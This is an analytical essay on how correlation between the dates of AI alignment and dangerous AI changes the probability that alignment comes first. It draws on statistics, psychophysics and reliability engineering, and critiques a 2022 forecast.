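# The probability that alignment arrives before dangerous AI when the two dates are correlated

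## What does it mean for alignment to arrive first?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend. It matters most for systems that could do enormous harm if they pursue something else. Researchers often picture a race between building such systems and finding methods to make them safe. Nobody knows when either effort will succeed.

The *alignment date*, A, is when a method good enough to make dangerous AI safe becomes available. The *capability date*, C, is when AI that could cause a catastrophe if misaligned first exists. The *gap* is C minus A, in years. If a method is ready in 2031 and the dangerous system appears in 2035, the gap is +4 and alignment has come first. The *success probability* is the probability that the gap is positive.

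The probability that alignment arrives first is a degree of belief, because dangerous AI will arrive for the first time only once and there are no earlier cases from which to calculate a frequency. Someone who puts it at 40% thinks success is about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 40 of the 100 balls are red. Another well-informed person may say 15%, and the outcome alone will not settle which of them judged better. Any correlation between the two dates is also a belief, about how much evidence on one date should change a person's estimate of the other.

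### Two distributions and what joins them

A probability distribution over many years describes a belief about either date better than a single year does. Its mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability, and its median is the date with half the probability on either side. The mean and median are equal when the distribution is symmetrical, but a long tail of late dates makes the mean later than the median. The standard deviation, or *spread*, measures how far the dates typically lie from the mean. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68% of the probability lies within one spread of the mean and about 95% within two.

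As a base example, suppose the arrival date of alignment, A, is normally distributed with a mean of 2037, and that of dangerous AI, C, is normally distributed with a mean of 2034, both with a standard deviation of 5 years. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Alignment then has roughly a two-thirds chance of arriving between 2032 and 2042, and dangerous AI has roughly the same chance of arriving between 2029 and 2039. Alignment arrives three years later on average, but the ranges overlap so much that it could easily come first.

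The probability that alignment arrives first depends on how likely each pair of dates is, such as alignment in 2033 and dangerous AI in 2036. The *joint distribution*, which covers both dates at once, gives these probabilities. The two bell curves are not enough to determine them, because each is a *marginal distribution*, which describes one date and ignores the other.

In the simplest joint distribution, the two dates are independent, so learning one would not change the probabilities for the other. The probability of any pair of dates is then the product of their separate probabilities, which gives a success probability of about 34% in the base example. Correlation, written rho, measures one kind of departure from independence on a scale from -1 to 1. It is positive when the dates tend to be both early or both late, as they might if cheaper computing sped up both kinds of research. Independent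 dates have a correlation of zero, but some dependent dates do too.

A simpler version of the example shows why this matters. Suppose alignment arrives in either 2032 or 2042, with equal probability, and dangerous AI arrives in either 2029 or 2039, also with equal probability. The means and spreads are the same as before.

| | Dangerous AI early (2029) | Dangerous AI late (2039) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment early (2032)** | Failure: 25% if independent, 50% if always together | Success: 25% if independent, 0% if always together |
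| **Alignment late (2042)** | Failure: 25% if independent, 0% if always together | Failure: 25% if independent, 50% if always together |

Every row and column adds up to 50% under both assumptions, so the marginals are identical. Alignment arrives first only in the top right cell, where it is early and dangerous AI is late. The probability in that cell is 25% if the dates are independent, 10% if their correlation is 0.6, and zero if they are always early or late together. It rises to 50% if they always go opposite ways. The effect of positive correlation reverses when alignment is running ahead. If the dates are swapped, so that alignment comes in 2029 or 2039 and dangerous AI in 2032 or 2042, the probability that alignment arrives first is 75% under independence and 100% if the dates always move together.

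### A calculation from 2022

People often argue about when powerful AI will arrive, but they rarely estimate when alignment will be solved. *Safety timelines* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Apart Research, is one of the few explicit attempts. It began with fourteen people in London drawing on a whiteboard their expectations for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They then tried to do the same for alignment. Very few of them had thought about it before, and those who gave an answer put it about fifteen years away, in 2037.

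The paper modelled the alignment date as a normal distribution with a median of 2037 and a spread of 10 years, and described this as optimistic. For the other date, it used the forecast for "weak AGI", a less demanding version of the milestone, on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The simulation repeatedly drew one date at random from each distribution, and alignment came first in 58.73% of the draws.

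*Safety timelines* used the alignment distribution to discount the risk of catastrophe. It started with 28.73%, the mean of 24 people's estimates of the chance that AGI leads to disaster. For each possible year of AGI's arrival, it reduced that risk according to the probability that a solution would exist by then. It assumed a 90% chance that a solution would lead to human flourishing.

The 58.73% looks too high for the weak AGI forecast in the calculation's formula. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) recorded the platform's medians on 31 October 2022, the month after the calculation appeared, as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for the stronger version. A median of 2028 puts half the probability of AGI before that year, while the normal distribution for alignment, centred on 2037 with a spread of 10, puts only 18% before then. Alignment can therefore come first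 in at most 18% of the draws where AGI arrives before 2028. Even if it came first in all the remaining draws, the total could not pass about 59%. To get 58.73%, the AGI forecast would have to put almost no probability on the 2030s and 2040s. A normal distribution centred on the stronger forecast's median of 2040, also with a spread of 10, gives 58.4% without that gap. The calculation may have used something closer to the stronger forecast than to the weak one.

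Both inputs are out of date. The alignment date came from a few people at one gathering before the release of ChatGPT. The AGI forecasts have since changed. In 2026, the Metaculus median was September 2027 for the weaker milestone and November 2030 for the stronger one.

One reader's objection has lasted better. The reader pointed out that the formula samples the two dates independently and asked whether that wasn't "really unlikely to be true". The reader argued that AI might help researchers develop better-aligned AI, that new ideas about AGI might open new avenues in alignment, and that progress in alignment would very likely feed back into AGI. All of these would tend to bring the two dates closer together. The reader also noted that an AI takeover would damage humanity's ability to find a solution. This is surely right, but it cannot change the success probability, because a takeover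 delays alignment only in cases where dangerous AI has already come first.

The authors largely agreed. They replied that many such dynamics could arise, which was one reason they had used the calculation only to illustrate that someone could work out the probability after modelling those dynamics. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the 58.73% figure with little support. The discount on catastrophe has the same weakness. It uses the overall probability of a solution by, say, 2030, but the relevant figure is the probability of a solution by 2030 *given that AGI arrives in 2030*. The two are equal only if the dates are independent.

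### Does alignment have a date?

A more basic objection is that there may be no date A on which alignment arrives. Dangerous AI might at least arrive with a particular system, but alignment looks more like a slow accumulation of partial successes.

It would be hard to pick a day in recent AI development on which alignment arrived. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, described his team's best overall measure, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and a separate model judges the result. By this measure, which he considers very imperfect, the Claude models of September 2025 were much better aligned than those of May, and November's were better again. He also wrote that alignment was still "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what the models produced. He called the problem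 unsolved for models whose actions people no longer understand.

What counts as alignment may also change over time. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to parenting, marriage and diplomacy, which people maintain and renegotiate but never finish. AI systems and people will both change, and it is unclear whose values the systems should serve. One commenter was unconvinced and suggested that an automated system generally competent at managing and negotiating such things could itself be called the solution. Alignment could then be solved, but the standard would be very high. The commenter had in mind a system that would also win out over its rivals, including humans, and acknowledged that many people think nobody should aim for that.

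*alignment is infinite* takes the objection further, arguing that a civilisation which keeps getting smarter will keep meeting new ways of thinking, and that no protocol written in advance can handle them all. A bright person in 1900 could hardly have identified the internet as something to manage, let alone understood it well enough to manage it. On this view, alignment would be among the last problems anyone solved, if it can be finished at all. If A is the date when alignment is finished in this sense, the probability of success is close to zero and the correlation hardly matters.

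For this calculation, alignment methods only need to work on the first dangerous system, so the target is fixed. Both kinds of progress can be measured on one scale, the capability of an AI system. Let c(t) be the capability of the most advanced system in existence at time t, and k(t) the capability of the most advanced system that known methods could make safe. Let d be the level at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. Dangerous AI arrives at C, the first time c reaches d, and alignment arrives at A, the first time k reaches d. Both dates are well defined even if c and k rise gradually, without any breakthrough.

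Even *alignment is infinite* leaves room for this. It separates the endless problem from "small alignment problems", and counts creating some smarter-than-human system that is fine to create, at a given time, as a finite problem. Its examples of such systems are next year's humanity, genetically enhanced people and uploaded minds, so the concession is narrower than it sounds. Leike's target is nearer to the threshold: a model about as good as humans at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to take over the work of aligning its successors. Such a model would be a way to raise k, but A still comes only when k reaches d.

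Because nobody knows where d lies, the threshold reading implies some positive correlation between the two dates, even without a common cause in the world. If catastrophe takes a more capable system than people expect, dangerous AI comes later, and so do safety methods good enough for it. Using a single capability scale is also a simplification, because a method that works on one kind of system may fail on another that is equally capable.

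Alignment can be ahead at the threshold and fall behind later. Suppose that k doubles every two years and c doubles every year, and that alignment reaches d two years before dangerous AI does. The calculation counts this as a success with a gap of +2. On the day the first dangerous system appears, known methods can handle a system twice as capable. Two years later c catches up with k, and after that nobody knows how to make the most advanced systems safe.

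A solution can also exist and do no good. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) counts the problem as solved when someone has built superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw on their main abilities, and has avoided a loss of control. The solution need not work for still more capable systems, or protect the world even for the next few decades. A rogue AI might already be loose when the solution comes. The people who have the solution might be much less powerful than more reckless developers, or it might be too slow or costly to use in a race. Carlsmith's definition cannot be used for A, because it requires someone to have already built superintelligence, so the problem could never be "solved" in his sense before dangerous AI exists. A has to be the date when the method exists, before anyone applies it to such a system.

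People also might not recognise that date when it comes. If Anyone Builds It's *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, which concerns artificial superintelligence, points out that scholars agreed that the Sun circles the Earth long before they found the right answer. A field could similarly agree that it had a solution years before it had one, and a developer who trusted that agreement would go ahead before A.

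The opposite error is also possible, since C before A does not have to end in disaster. The safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), that progress is smooth and no new model will gain a decisive advantage, so "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". If he is right, we could survive a negative gap of a year or two. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that a lot starts breaking down once models are far beyond human ability, which suggests that recovering from early failures may be little evidence that we could recover from later ones. The success probability is the chance that the method exists when the first dangerous system appears, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe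 could be higher or lower.

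## How does correlation change the probability when both dates are normally distributed?

Alignment arrives first when the gap between the two dates, C minus A, is positive. In the standard model, when both dates are normally distributed, the gap is too. The probability that alignment arrives first is the share of that distribution above zero. This share depends on the gap's mean and spread, and correlation changes only the spread.

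### The spread of the gap

The mean gap is the mean of C minus the mean of A, so it doesn't depend on the correlation. In the base example, alignment is centred on 2037 and dangerous AI on 2034, so the mean gap is −3 years.

To find the spread of the gap, let x be the number of years by which alignment arrives later than its mean date, and y the same for dangerous AI. Either is negative if its date comes early. The gap then differs from its mean by y − x. For example, if alignment is four years late and dangerous AI is one year late, the gap is three years below its mean, at −6.

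The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from the mean, and the spread is the square root of the variance. For the gap, the squared distance is

(y − x)² = y² + x² − 2xy

The next step is to average each term over all possible outcomes. The average of y² is the variance of C, and the average of x² is the variance of A. The average of xy is the *covariance*, which is positive if the two dates tend to miss their means in the same direction. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two spreads, so the covariance equals rho × sd(A) × sd(C), where sd stands for standard deviation. Putting the terms together gives

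var(gap) = var(A) + var(C) − 2 × rho × sd(A) × sd(C)

With both spreads at 5 years, the variance of the gap is 25 + 25 − 50 × rho, or 50 × (1 − rho). If the dates are independent, the variance is 50 and the spread of the gap is 7.1 years, which is wider than the spread of either date because errors in both affect the gap. The spread falls to 5 years at a correlation of 0.5 and to 3.2 years at 0.8. At a correlation of 1 it is zero, because both dates are always early or late by the same number of years, and the gap is always −3 years. At −1 the spread reaches 10 years, because whenever one date is later than expected, the other is earlier by the same amount.

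This formula holds for any two dates with finite variances, even if they are not normally distributed. Using it to find the effect of correlation requires holding both means and both spreads fixed as rho rises, but a real shared cause may change them too.

### From the spread to a probability

Assume now that A and C have a *bivariate normal* distribution. Each date then follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum or difference of the two, including the gap. (Two dates can each follow a bell curve without meeting this condition, so it is a real assumption about how they move together.)

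Shifting and rescaling turn any bell curve into the standard one, which has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Phi(z) is the probability that a draw from this curve falls below z. Half the curve lies below its mean, so Phi(0) is 50%. Phi(1) is about 84%, and Phi(−1) is about 16%.

To use Phi, measure the gap in units of its own spread. The gap is positive when it exceeds its mean by more than minus the mean gap. In the base example it has to beat its mean of −3 by more than 3 years. If the correlation is 0.5, the spread is 5 years, so the gap has to land more than 0.6 spreads above its mean. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, that is as likely as a standard draw below −0.6, and Phi(−0.6) is 27%. In general,

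success probability = Phi(mean gap ÷ spread of the gap)

The table applies this to the base example and to its mirror image, in which alignment is three years ahead on average.

| Correlation | Spread of the gap | Success, alignment 3 years behind on average | Success, alignment 3 years ahead on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.0 years | 38% | 62% |
| −0.5 | 8.7 years | 36% | 64% |
| 0 | 7.1 years | 34% | 66% |
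| 0.5 | 5.0 years | 27% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 years | 17% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 1.6 years | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 0 years | 0% | 100% |

Modest correlations change the probability only slightly. In the base example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the probability by about six percentage points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers it by about fourteen. Ignoring a correlation of around 0.3 would put the estimate off by only three points.

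Accepting the dramatic figures at the bottom requires a lot of confidence about the gap between the two dates. With a correlation of 0.95, the gap has a 95% chance of lying between about −6.1 and +0.1 years. Someone who accepts that correlation cannot place either date to within a decade, yet claims to know the gap to within about three years either way. This is a strong claim, though it is possible if nearly all the uncertainty is about something that moves both dates equally.

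### A formula from 1927

The same calculation appeared almost a century ago in the psychology of perception. People who compare two similar weights many times do not always call the same one heavier. In *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), Thurstone proposed that each stimulus produces an impression that fluctuates, usually along a bell curve, and that a person judges the first weight heavier whenever its impression is stronger. The proportion of such judgments is therefore the share of the bell curve for the first impression minus the second that lies above zero. The probability that alignment arrives before dangerous AI can be calculated the same way, with the two dates in place of the two impressions.

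Thurstone at first took the fluctuations to be uncorrelated, which he thought "a fairly safe assumption". He gave the correlated version in a list of assumptions, with the comment that the numerical solution then becomes unwieldy. Later that year, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, made the correlated version the general law and explained why the correlation could have either sign. Someone in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in two handwriting specimens at once, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast works the other way, since a specimen that looks unusually fine can make the one beside it look worse. The full equation, as Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, printed it, is

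S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ − S₂ is the distance between the two usual impressions, which corresponds to the mean gap. The square root is the spread of the difference, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the separate spreads and r is the correlation. Phi(x₁₂) is the observed proportion of judgments. Dividing both sides by the square root and applying Phi gives the success probability formula. The base example with independent dates corresponds to Thurstone's Case V, the simplest of his five versions, with equal spreads and zero correlation.

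Thurstone used the equation in reverse. He could not observe impressions, so he used the proportion of judgments to calculate how far apart they were. If every pair of specimens had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than equations, so he had to assume a single correlation for the whole series. Even then, he needed at least five specimens, which give ten equations for nine unknowns.

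The same difficulty is worse for forecasts of the two dates, because there is only one pair of dates. A person who puts the success probability at 27% might expect alignment to arrive three years after dangerous AI, with a correlation of 0.5 between the dates, or 4.2 years after, with the dates independent. Both beliefs give the same percentage, but they differ on how much news about one date should change the forecast for the other.

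Engineers use the formula to estimate how likely a part is to break. In a *stress-strength* model, a component's strength and the stress it faces are both uncertain, and it survives if its strength is greater. The book *The Stress-Strength Model And Its Generalizations* credits Birnbaum, in 1956, as perhaps one of the first to treat the problem this way. In the race, C corresponds to strength and A to stress. Strength and stress can also be correlated, because engineers who expect harsh conditions tend to build stronger parts.

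*Stress-strength Reliability for Equi-correlated Multivariate Normal and its estimation* (Goswami and Seal, 2022) extends the calculation to systems with several correlated stresses and several correlated strengths. It takes a weighted sum of the stresses and another of the strengths, divides the mean of their difference by its standard deviation, and applies Phi to the result. With one stress and one strength, the variance of the difference reduces to 2 × (1 − rho) times the variance of either, as in the base example.

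### Which way correlation pushes

With the means and spreads fixed, more correlation lowers the success probability if alignment is behind on average and raises it if alignment is ahead, which is why the two right-hand columns of the table move in opposite directions. If the two means are equal, correlation has no effect.

To prove this, write m for the mean gap and s for its spread, so that the success probability is Phi(m/s). The variance s² falls by 2 × sd(A) × sd(C) for each unit increase in rho, so s itself changes at the rate −sd(A) × sd(C)/s. The slope of Phi at any point is the height of the standard bell curve there, usually written as a small phi. The chain rule then gives the rate at which the success probability changes with rho:

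phi(m/s) × m × sd(A) × sd(C) ÷ s³

The height of the bell curve and the spreads are all positive, so whether more correlation raises or lowers the probability depends only on the sign of m, the mean gap. Because s³ is in the denominator, adding correlation has a much larger effect when correlation is already high. In the base example, the rate is about −0.08 when rho is zero, so raising the correlation by 0.1 lowers the probability by roughly 0.8 percentage points. At a correlation of 0.8, the rate is about −0.6, and the same increase lowers the probability by six points or more.

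Thurstone suggested that practice at a comparison reduces the fluctuation in each impression without changing its usual value. A trained observer comparing two lights picks the brighter one more often, though neither looks brighter than before. Positive correlation similarly reduces the fluctuation in the difference between the two dates without changing the average difference, so the date with the earlier mean comes first more often. If alignment has the later mean, it can arrive first only through something like a lucky breakthrough or an unexpected slowdown in AI. Such events are less likely to change the order when whatever speeds up one side also speeds up the other.

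The rule also means that correlation cannot move the probability across 50%. Phi of a negative number is always below one half, so if alignment arrives later than dangerous AI on average, the probability that it arrives first stays below 50% at any correlation. In the base example, it reaches only 38% even at a correlation of −1.

When the means are equal, m is zero and the success probability is Phi(0), or 50%, for every correlation below 1. If the correlation is exactly 1 and the spreads are also equal, the two dates always coincide, so the gap is never positive and the success probability is zero. If the spreads differ, the probability is still 50% at a correlation of 1.

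Other distributions give the same result when the two sides are suitably matched. Vila, Saulo and colleagues (2024) studied a skewed model that engineers use for the time until a material cracks from fatigue, in *A new unit-bimodal distribution based on correlated Birnbaum-Saunders random variables*. When the two scale parameters are equal, each variable has a 50% chance of being the larger at every correlation between −1 and 1. The scale parameter in this model is the median. Variables with equal medians can still have different means, so comparing means can mislead when the distributions are skewed.

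*Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (Mohtashami-Borzadaran, Amini and colleagues, 2020) describes components that fail when shocks hit them, and considers which of two components fails first. With equal failure rates, each had a 50% chance of failing first, even though an early failure of one tended to go with a late failure of the other. This follows from symmetry, because the two orders are equally likely whenever swapping the two dates leaves their joint distribution unchanged and ties are impossible.

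When the correlation is high, a small disagreement about the mean gap has a larger effect on the probability. Suppose one forecaster expects alignment a year before dangerous AI on average and another expects it a year after, and both use a standard deviation of 5 years for each date. If the dates are independent, their probabilities that alignment arrives first are 56% and 44%. If both assume a correlation of 0.95, the probabilities are 74% and 26%. One forecaster can therefore seem optimistic and the other pessimistic even though their mean gaps differ by only two years.

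The rule also suggests how correlation would have changed the 58.73% in *Safety timelines*, which sampled its two dates independently. A normal curve for AGI centred on 2040, with a spread of 10 years, nearly reproduced that figure. With that curve, the central date for alignment was three years before the one for AGI, and a positive correlation would have raised the probability, to 62% at a correlation of 0.5 and 68% at 0.8. If the AGI forecast was actually centred on 2028, the central date for alignment was nine years after it, and the same correlation would have lowered the probability. The objection that the dates were unlikely to be independent was a good one, but it does not by itself show that the calculation was too optimistic.

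### Why the answer may never become certain

The probabilities in the table reach 0% and 100% only because the two dates have equal spreads. Suppose the alignment date is much harder to predict, with a spread of 10 years, while the spread for dangerous AI stays at 5. The variance of the gap is then 125 − 100 × rho. Even at a correlation of 1, the variance is 25, so the spread is 5 years. In general, the spread of the gap cannot be smaller than the difference between the spreads of the two dates.

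With the base example's means, the success probability in this case is 39% for independent dates, 33% at a correlation of 0.8, and 27% at a correlation of 1. The probability falls, as the sign rule predicts, but perfect correlation now reduces it by only 12 points. If the alignment date had a spread of 20 years, perfect correlation would reduce the probability only from 44% to 42%, because nearly all the uncertainty would be about the alignment date.

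Even with perfect correlation, alignment can arrive first here because the two dates move by different amounts. When both are one spread early, alignment arrives in 2027 and dangerous AI in 2029. When both are one spread late, dangerous AI arrives in 2039 and alignment in 2047. The two dates coincide in 2031, so alignment arrives first only if both fall before then. If the spreads are swapped, so that dangerous AI has the wider one, the probability is still 27%, but alignment arrives first only if both dates fall after 2040.

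Engineers have also learned to distrust near-certain answers from the normal model because it can greatly underestimate failure rates. *A Note on a Difficulty Inherent in Estimating Reliability from Stress-Strength Relationships* (Harris and Soms, 1980) describes equipment with an average strength of 84.6 and an average stress of 53.7, a gap of about five standard deviations of the difference. The normal model implied about three failures in ten million, but about one device in a thousand failed in service.

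Harris and Soms proposed that roughly one device in a thousand had a flaw that put the device outside the bell curve fitted to normal devices. A test of 100 devices would have missed the flaw about 90% of the time. They also calculated the effect of estimating the means and spreads from samples of 100. This raised the upper limit on the failure probability to only a little more than double the original figure, whereas the flaw multiplied the failure probability by more than three thousand. Better estimates of the means and spreads would not have revealed the problem, because the model had the wrong shape.

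The bottom rows of the table have the same weakness. At a correlation of 0.99, the base example gives alignment about a one in 90,000 chance of coming first. If there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong and the dates are independent, alignment would come first in about a third of those cases. That raises the overall probability to 1.7%, more than a thousand times the original figure. A forecaster with serious doubts about the model should not report a success probability near one in 90,000. The normal model is more useful in the middle of the range, where a small error in the tails changes the answer by a percentage point or two.

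### The time it takes to put a method in place

A is the date when a good enough method exists. Developers still have to build it into their systems and check that it works there, and competitors may be slow to adopt it. If this takes L years, the method is in place in time only if A + L comes before C. A fixed lag reduces the mean gap by L years and leaves the spread unchanged.

Hepburn used a lag of this kind in *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, a post about setting deadlines for alignment research. The post starts from a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051. Hepburn thought a deadline at the median left far too much chance of finishing late, so he set it at the 10% point instead. He then assumed five years between a "whiteboard solution", a newly sketched idea, and a working implementation, which moved the due date for the idea to 2031.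 Since projects usually overrun, he took off another five years, for a target of 2026, 25 years before the median forecast.

Hepburn chose these numbers for ease of demonstration, and many forecasters now expect powerful AI much sooner. The example still shows how a lag can reverse the sign of the mean gap. Researchers who expected a whiteboard solution in 2048 would seem to be three years ahead of the 2051 median, but five years of implementation would put them two years behind it.

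The next table shows the same subtraction with the base example's 5-year spreads. Alignment arrives three years before dangerous AI on average, and the right-hand column adds a five-year lag.

| Correlation | Method exists in time | Method is in place in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 10% |

If alignment is expected to be discovered before dangerous AI arrives, a higher correlation between the two dates makes that order more likely. But once the lag between discovering a solution and finishing it exceeds alignment's expected lead, a higher correlation makes dangerous AI more likely to arrive before the finished solution. Ignoring the lag overstates the chance of success by about 28 percentage points if the dates are independent and by about 57 if their correlation is 0.8.

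Hepburn's own plan leaves a wide enough margin to avoid the reversal, so correlation still helps. A normal curve with its median in 2051 and a 10% chance before 2036 has a standard deviation of 11.7 years. If researchers expect to have a solution in place by 2036, they are 15 years ahead on average after allowing for the lag. If their completion date has a standard deviation of 5 years, their chance of being in time is 88% when the two dates are independent and 97% when the correlation is 0.8.

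There might also be a grace period between the first dangerous system and the first irreversible disaster, which would offset part of the lag. Three years of grace would change the mean gap in the table from −2 to +1. Correlation would then help again, raising the chance of being in time from 56% at zero correlation to 62% at 0.8. Both delays are hard to estimate, and an error of two or three years in the difference between them can reverse the effect of correlation.

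An uncertain lag also limits the effect of correlation. If the lag averages five years with a standard deviation of two, and is independent of both dates, its variance of 4 adds to the variance of the gap. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance of having a method in place in time is 30%, compared with 26% for a fixed lag. At a correlation of 1, it is 16%, compared with zero for a fixed lag. Alignment is behind on average, but the lag remains uncertain even when the two dates move together, so a method could still be in place in time.

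The lag may not be independent of the capability date. In the discussion of Hepburn's post, one reader doubted that anyone in 2050 would trust a method from a 2026 paper, because nobody yet knows how machine learning behaves at scale. The reader thought alignment research was much harder while models were small, so that AI timelines "somewhat dictate the progress of AI alignment research", and that a good five-year plan would include a test on an AI about as intelligent as a dog, if one existed. Hepburn replied that 2026 was the planned date for the solution and 2050 was roughly the median date for transformative AI, so the plan did not require the two to be that far apart.

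The last stage of alignment work, testing the method, may not be able to begin until AI is nearly dangerous. Suppose testing takes five years and requires systems that appear only three years before C. The method then cannot be in place until at least two years after dangerous AI arrives, even if someone devised it decades earlier. The chance of being in time is then zero at every correlation between A and C, and the only remedies are to shorten the testing or find a way to start it on weaker systems.

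## Does correlation matter when it comes from a shared cause?

In the base example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.8 while keeping the spread of each date at five years halves the success probability, from 34% to 17%. A shared cause can produce the same correlation and leave the success probability at 34%, so the effect of raising the correlation depends on what stays fixed.

### A delay that hits both dates

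Suppose something could hold up all AI research, including work on alignment, such as a long shortage of computer chips. Let S be this shared delay in years, with a negative value if research goes faster than expected. Each date is the sum of its own part, which the other date does not share, and S:

A = own part of A + S

C = own part of C + S

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap, and S cancels. If alignment would have arrived in 2036 and dangerous AI in 2033, a shared delay of six years moves them to 2042 and 2039, and alignment still arrives three years after dangerous AI. The same is true of every pair of dates, so the distribution of S doesn't affect the probability that alignment arrives first.

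Suppose the own parts are the two independent dates of the base example, and S is independent of both, with a mean of zero and a spread of 10 years. Each date then has a variance of 25 + 100 = 125 and a spread of 11.2 years. The covariance of the dates is 100, the variance of S, because S is all they have in common. Their correlation is therefore 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. The gap still has a mean of −3 years and a spread of 7.1 years, and the success probability is still 34%. If S had a spread of 20 years, the correlation would be 0.94 and the success probability would still be 34%.

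Medical researchers know that this can mislead them when they compare instruments. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) reports readings from 17 people who blew into two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94, yet the meters could differ by nearly 80 litres a minute. Much of the correlation came from the large differences between people's lungs. Among people with readings below 500 litres a minute the correlation was 0.88, and among the rest it was 0.90, although the meters agreed no worse within either group than they did overall. A wider range of lungs raises the correlation, but it does not make one meter any more likely to read higher than the other. In this sample the larger meter gave the higher first reading for seven of the 17 people, which can't be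 worked out from the correlation.

### Moving uncertainty instead of adding it

A model with a shared delay also gives the 17% figure if the delay accounts for part of the uncertainty that the forecaster had already stated. Each date keeps its variance of 25. At a correlation of 0.8, the shared delay contributes 20 of that, and the remaining 5 is specific to each date, with a standard deviation of 2.2 years. The shared delay doesn't affect the gap between the dates, so the gap's variance falls from 50 to 10, which gives the 17%.

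The next table compares the two changes at the same correlations.

| Correlation | Spread of each date, S added | Success, S added | Spread of each own part, uncertainty reassigned | Success, uncertainty reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 years | 34% | 5.0 years | 34% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 34% | 3.5 years | 27% |
| 0.8 | 11.2 years | 34% | 2.2 years | 17% |
| 0.94 | 20.6 years | 34% | 1.2 years | 4% |

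Models of loan defaults contain both kinds of change. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, gives each borrower a hidden score equal to √rho times a shared factor plus √(1 − rho) times a factor of the borrower's own. Both factors have a variance of 1, so the score does too, for any rho. Raising rho reassigns uncertainty from each borrower's own factor to the shared one. This doesn't change each borrower's chance of defaulting by a given date, but it makes it more likely that all the borrowers default by then and also more likely that none do.

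*Copula-Based Factor Model for Credit Risk Analysis* (2020) represents a worsening market differently, by making the shared factor more volatile. If two borrowers' scores each have a weight of 0.5 on that factor, their correlation is 0.25 when the factor has a spread of 1 and 0.57 when the spread is 2. The correlation rises because the shared factor adds uncertainty to both scores. The borrowers' own factors have not changed, so the difference between the scores is no more predictable than before.

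This is consistent with the rule that correlation lowers the probability of success when alignment is behind on average, because the rule compares joint distributions with the same marginals. A forecaster who starts with a spread of 11.2 years for each date and treats the dates as independent gets a success probability of 42%. If they then realise that a shared delay accounts for most of the uncertainty, the correlation becomes 0.8 and the probability falls to 34%. Another forecaster who starts with independent spreads of five years and then adds the shared delay reaches the same joint distribution, but their probability was already 34% and doesn't change. The two disagree about the effect of correlation only because they started from different forecasts.

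### When one date absorbs more of the delay

A shared cause can move the two dates by different amounts. A chip shortage of length S might delay dangerous AI by S but alignment by only 0.5 × S, if some alignment research needs little computing. The gap, measured as the dangerous AI date minus the alignment date, then increases by half of S.

If S has a spread of 10 years and alignment's date shifts by half of S, the variance of the gap rises from 50 to 75. The correlation between the dates is about 0.63, and the success probability is about 36%, slightly higher than with no shared cause. The remaining half of S makes the gap less predictable, which improves the odds of whichever is expected to arrive second. In the table, the date of dangerous AI always shifts by the whole of S, while alignment's share varies.

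| Alignment's share of S | Correlation | Spread of the gap | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.2 years | 40% |
| Half | 0.63 | 8.7 years | 36% |
| All | 0.80 | 7.1 years | 34% |
| One and a half times | 0.85 | 8.7 years | 36% |
| Twice | 0.87 | 12.2 years | 40% |

As the correlation rises down the table, the success probability falls from 40% at a correlation of zero, then recovers to 40% at 0.87. A forecaster who knew only the means and the correlation could not distinguish these cases from many others.

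Another way to calculate the probability is to fix S, find the probability for that value, and average over all values of S. Bairamov (2011) uses this method in *Copula representations and order statistics for conditionally independent random variables* to find the probability that one dependent quantity is smaller than another when both depend on a shared variable. If S moves both dates by its full amount, the probability is 34% for every value of S, so the average is also 34%. If S moves the alignment date by only half as much, a shared delay of 10 years raises the probability to 61%, and a speed-up of 10 years lowers it to 13%. These increases and decreases largely cancel out, and the average is 36%.

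The probability varies even more in Bairamov's example. The shared variable lowers one quantity as it raises the other, and the chance that the first is smaller ranges from 7% at one extreme of the shared variable to 67% at the other. The average is 34.4%, close to the 33.3% that independent quantities with the same marginals would give. A shared cause can therefore have a large effect on the outcome while hardly changing the overall probability.

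So far S has had a mean of zero, but its mean matters if the two dates absorb the delay unequally. Suppose the shared delay averages four years and alignment absorbs half of it. Dangerous AI moves back by four years on average and alignment by two, so the mean gap improves from −3 to −1 and the success probability rises to 45%. If alignment absorbs all of the delay and dangerous AI only half, the mean gap worsens to −5 and the probability is 28%. If the delay averaged more than six years and alignment absorbed half, the probability would exceed one half, which added uncertainty alone can't achieve because it only pulls the probability toward one half. A forecaster who expects a slowdown would probably learn more by asking which date it delays more than by asking how much correlation it creates.

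### A race at a shared speed

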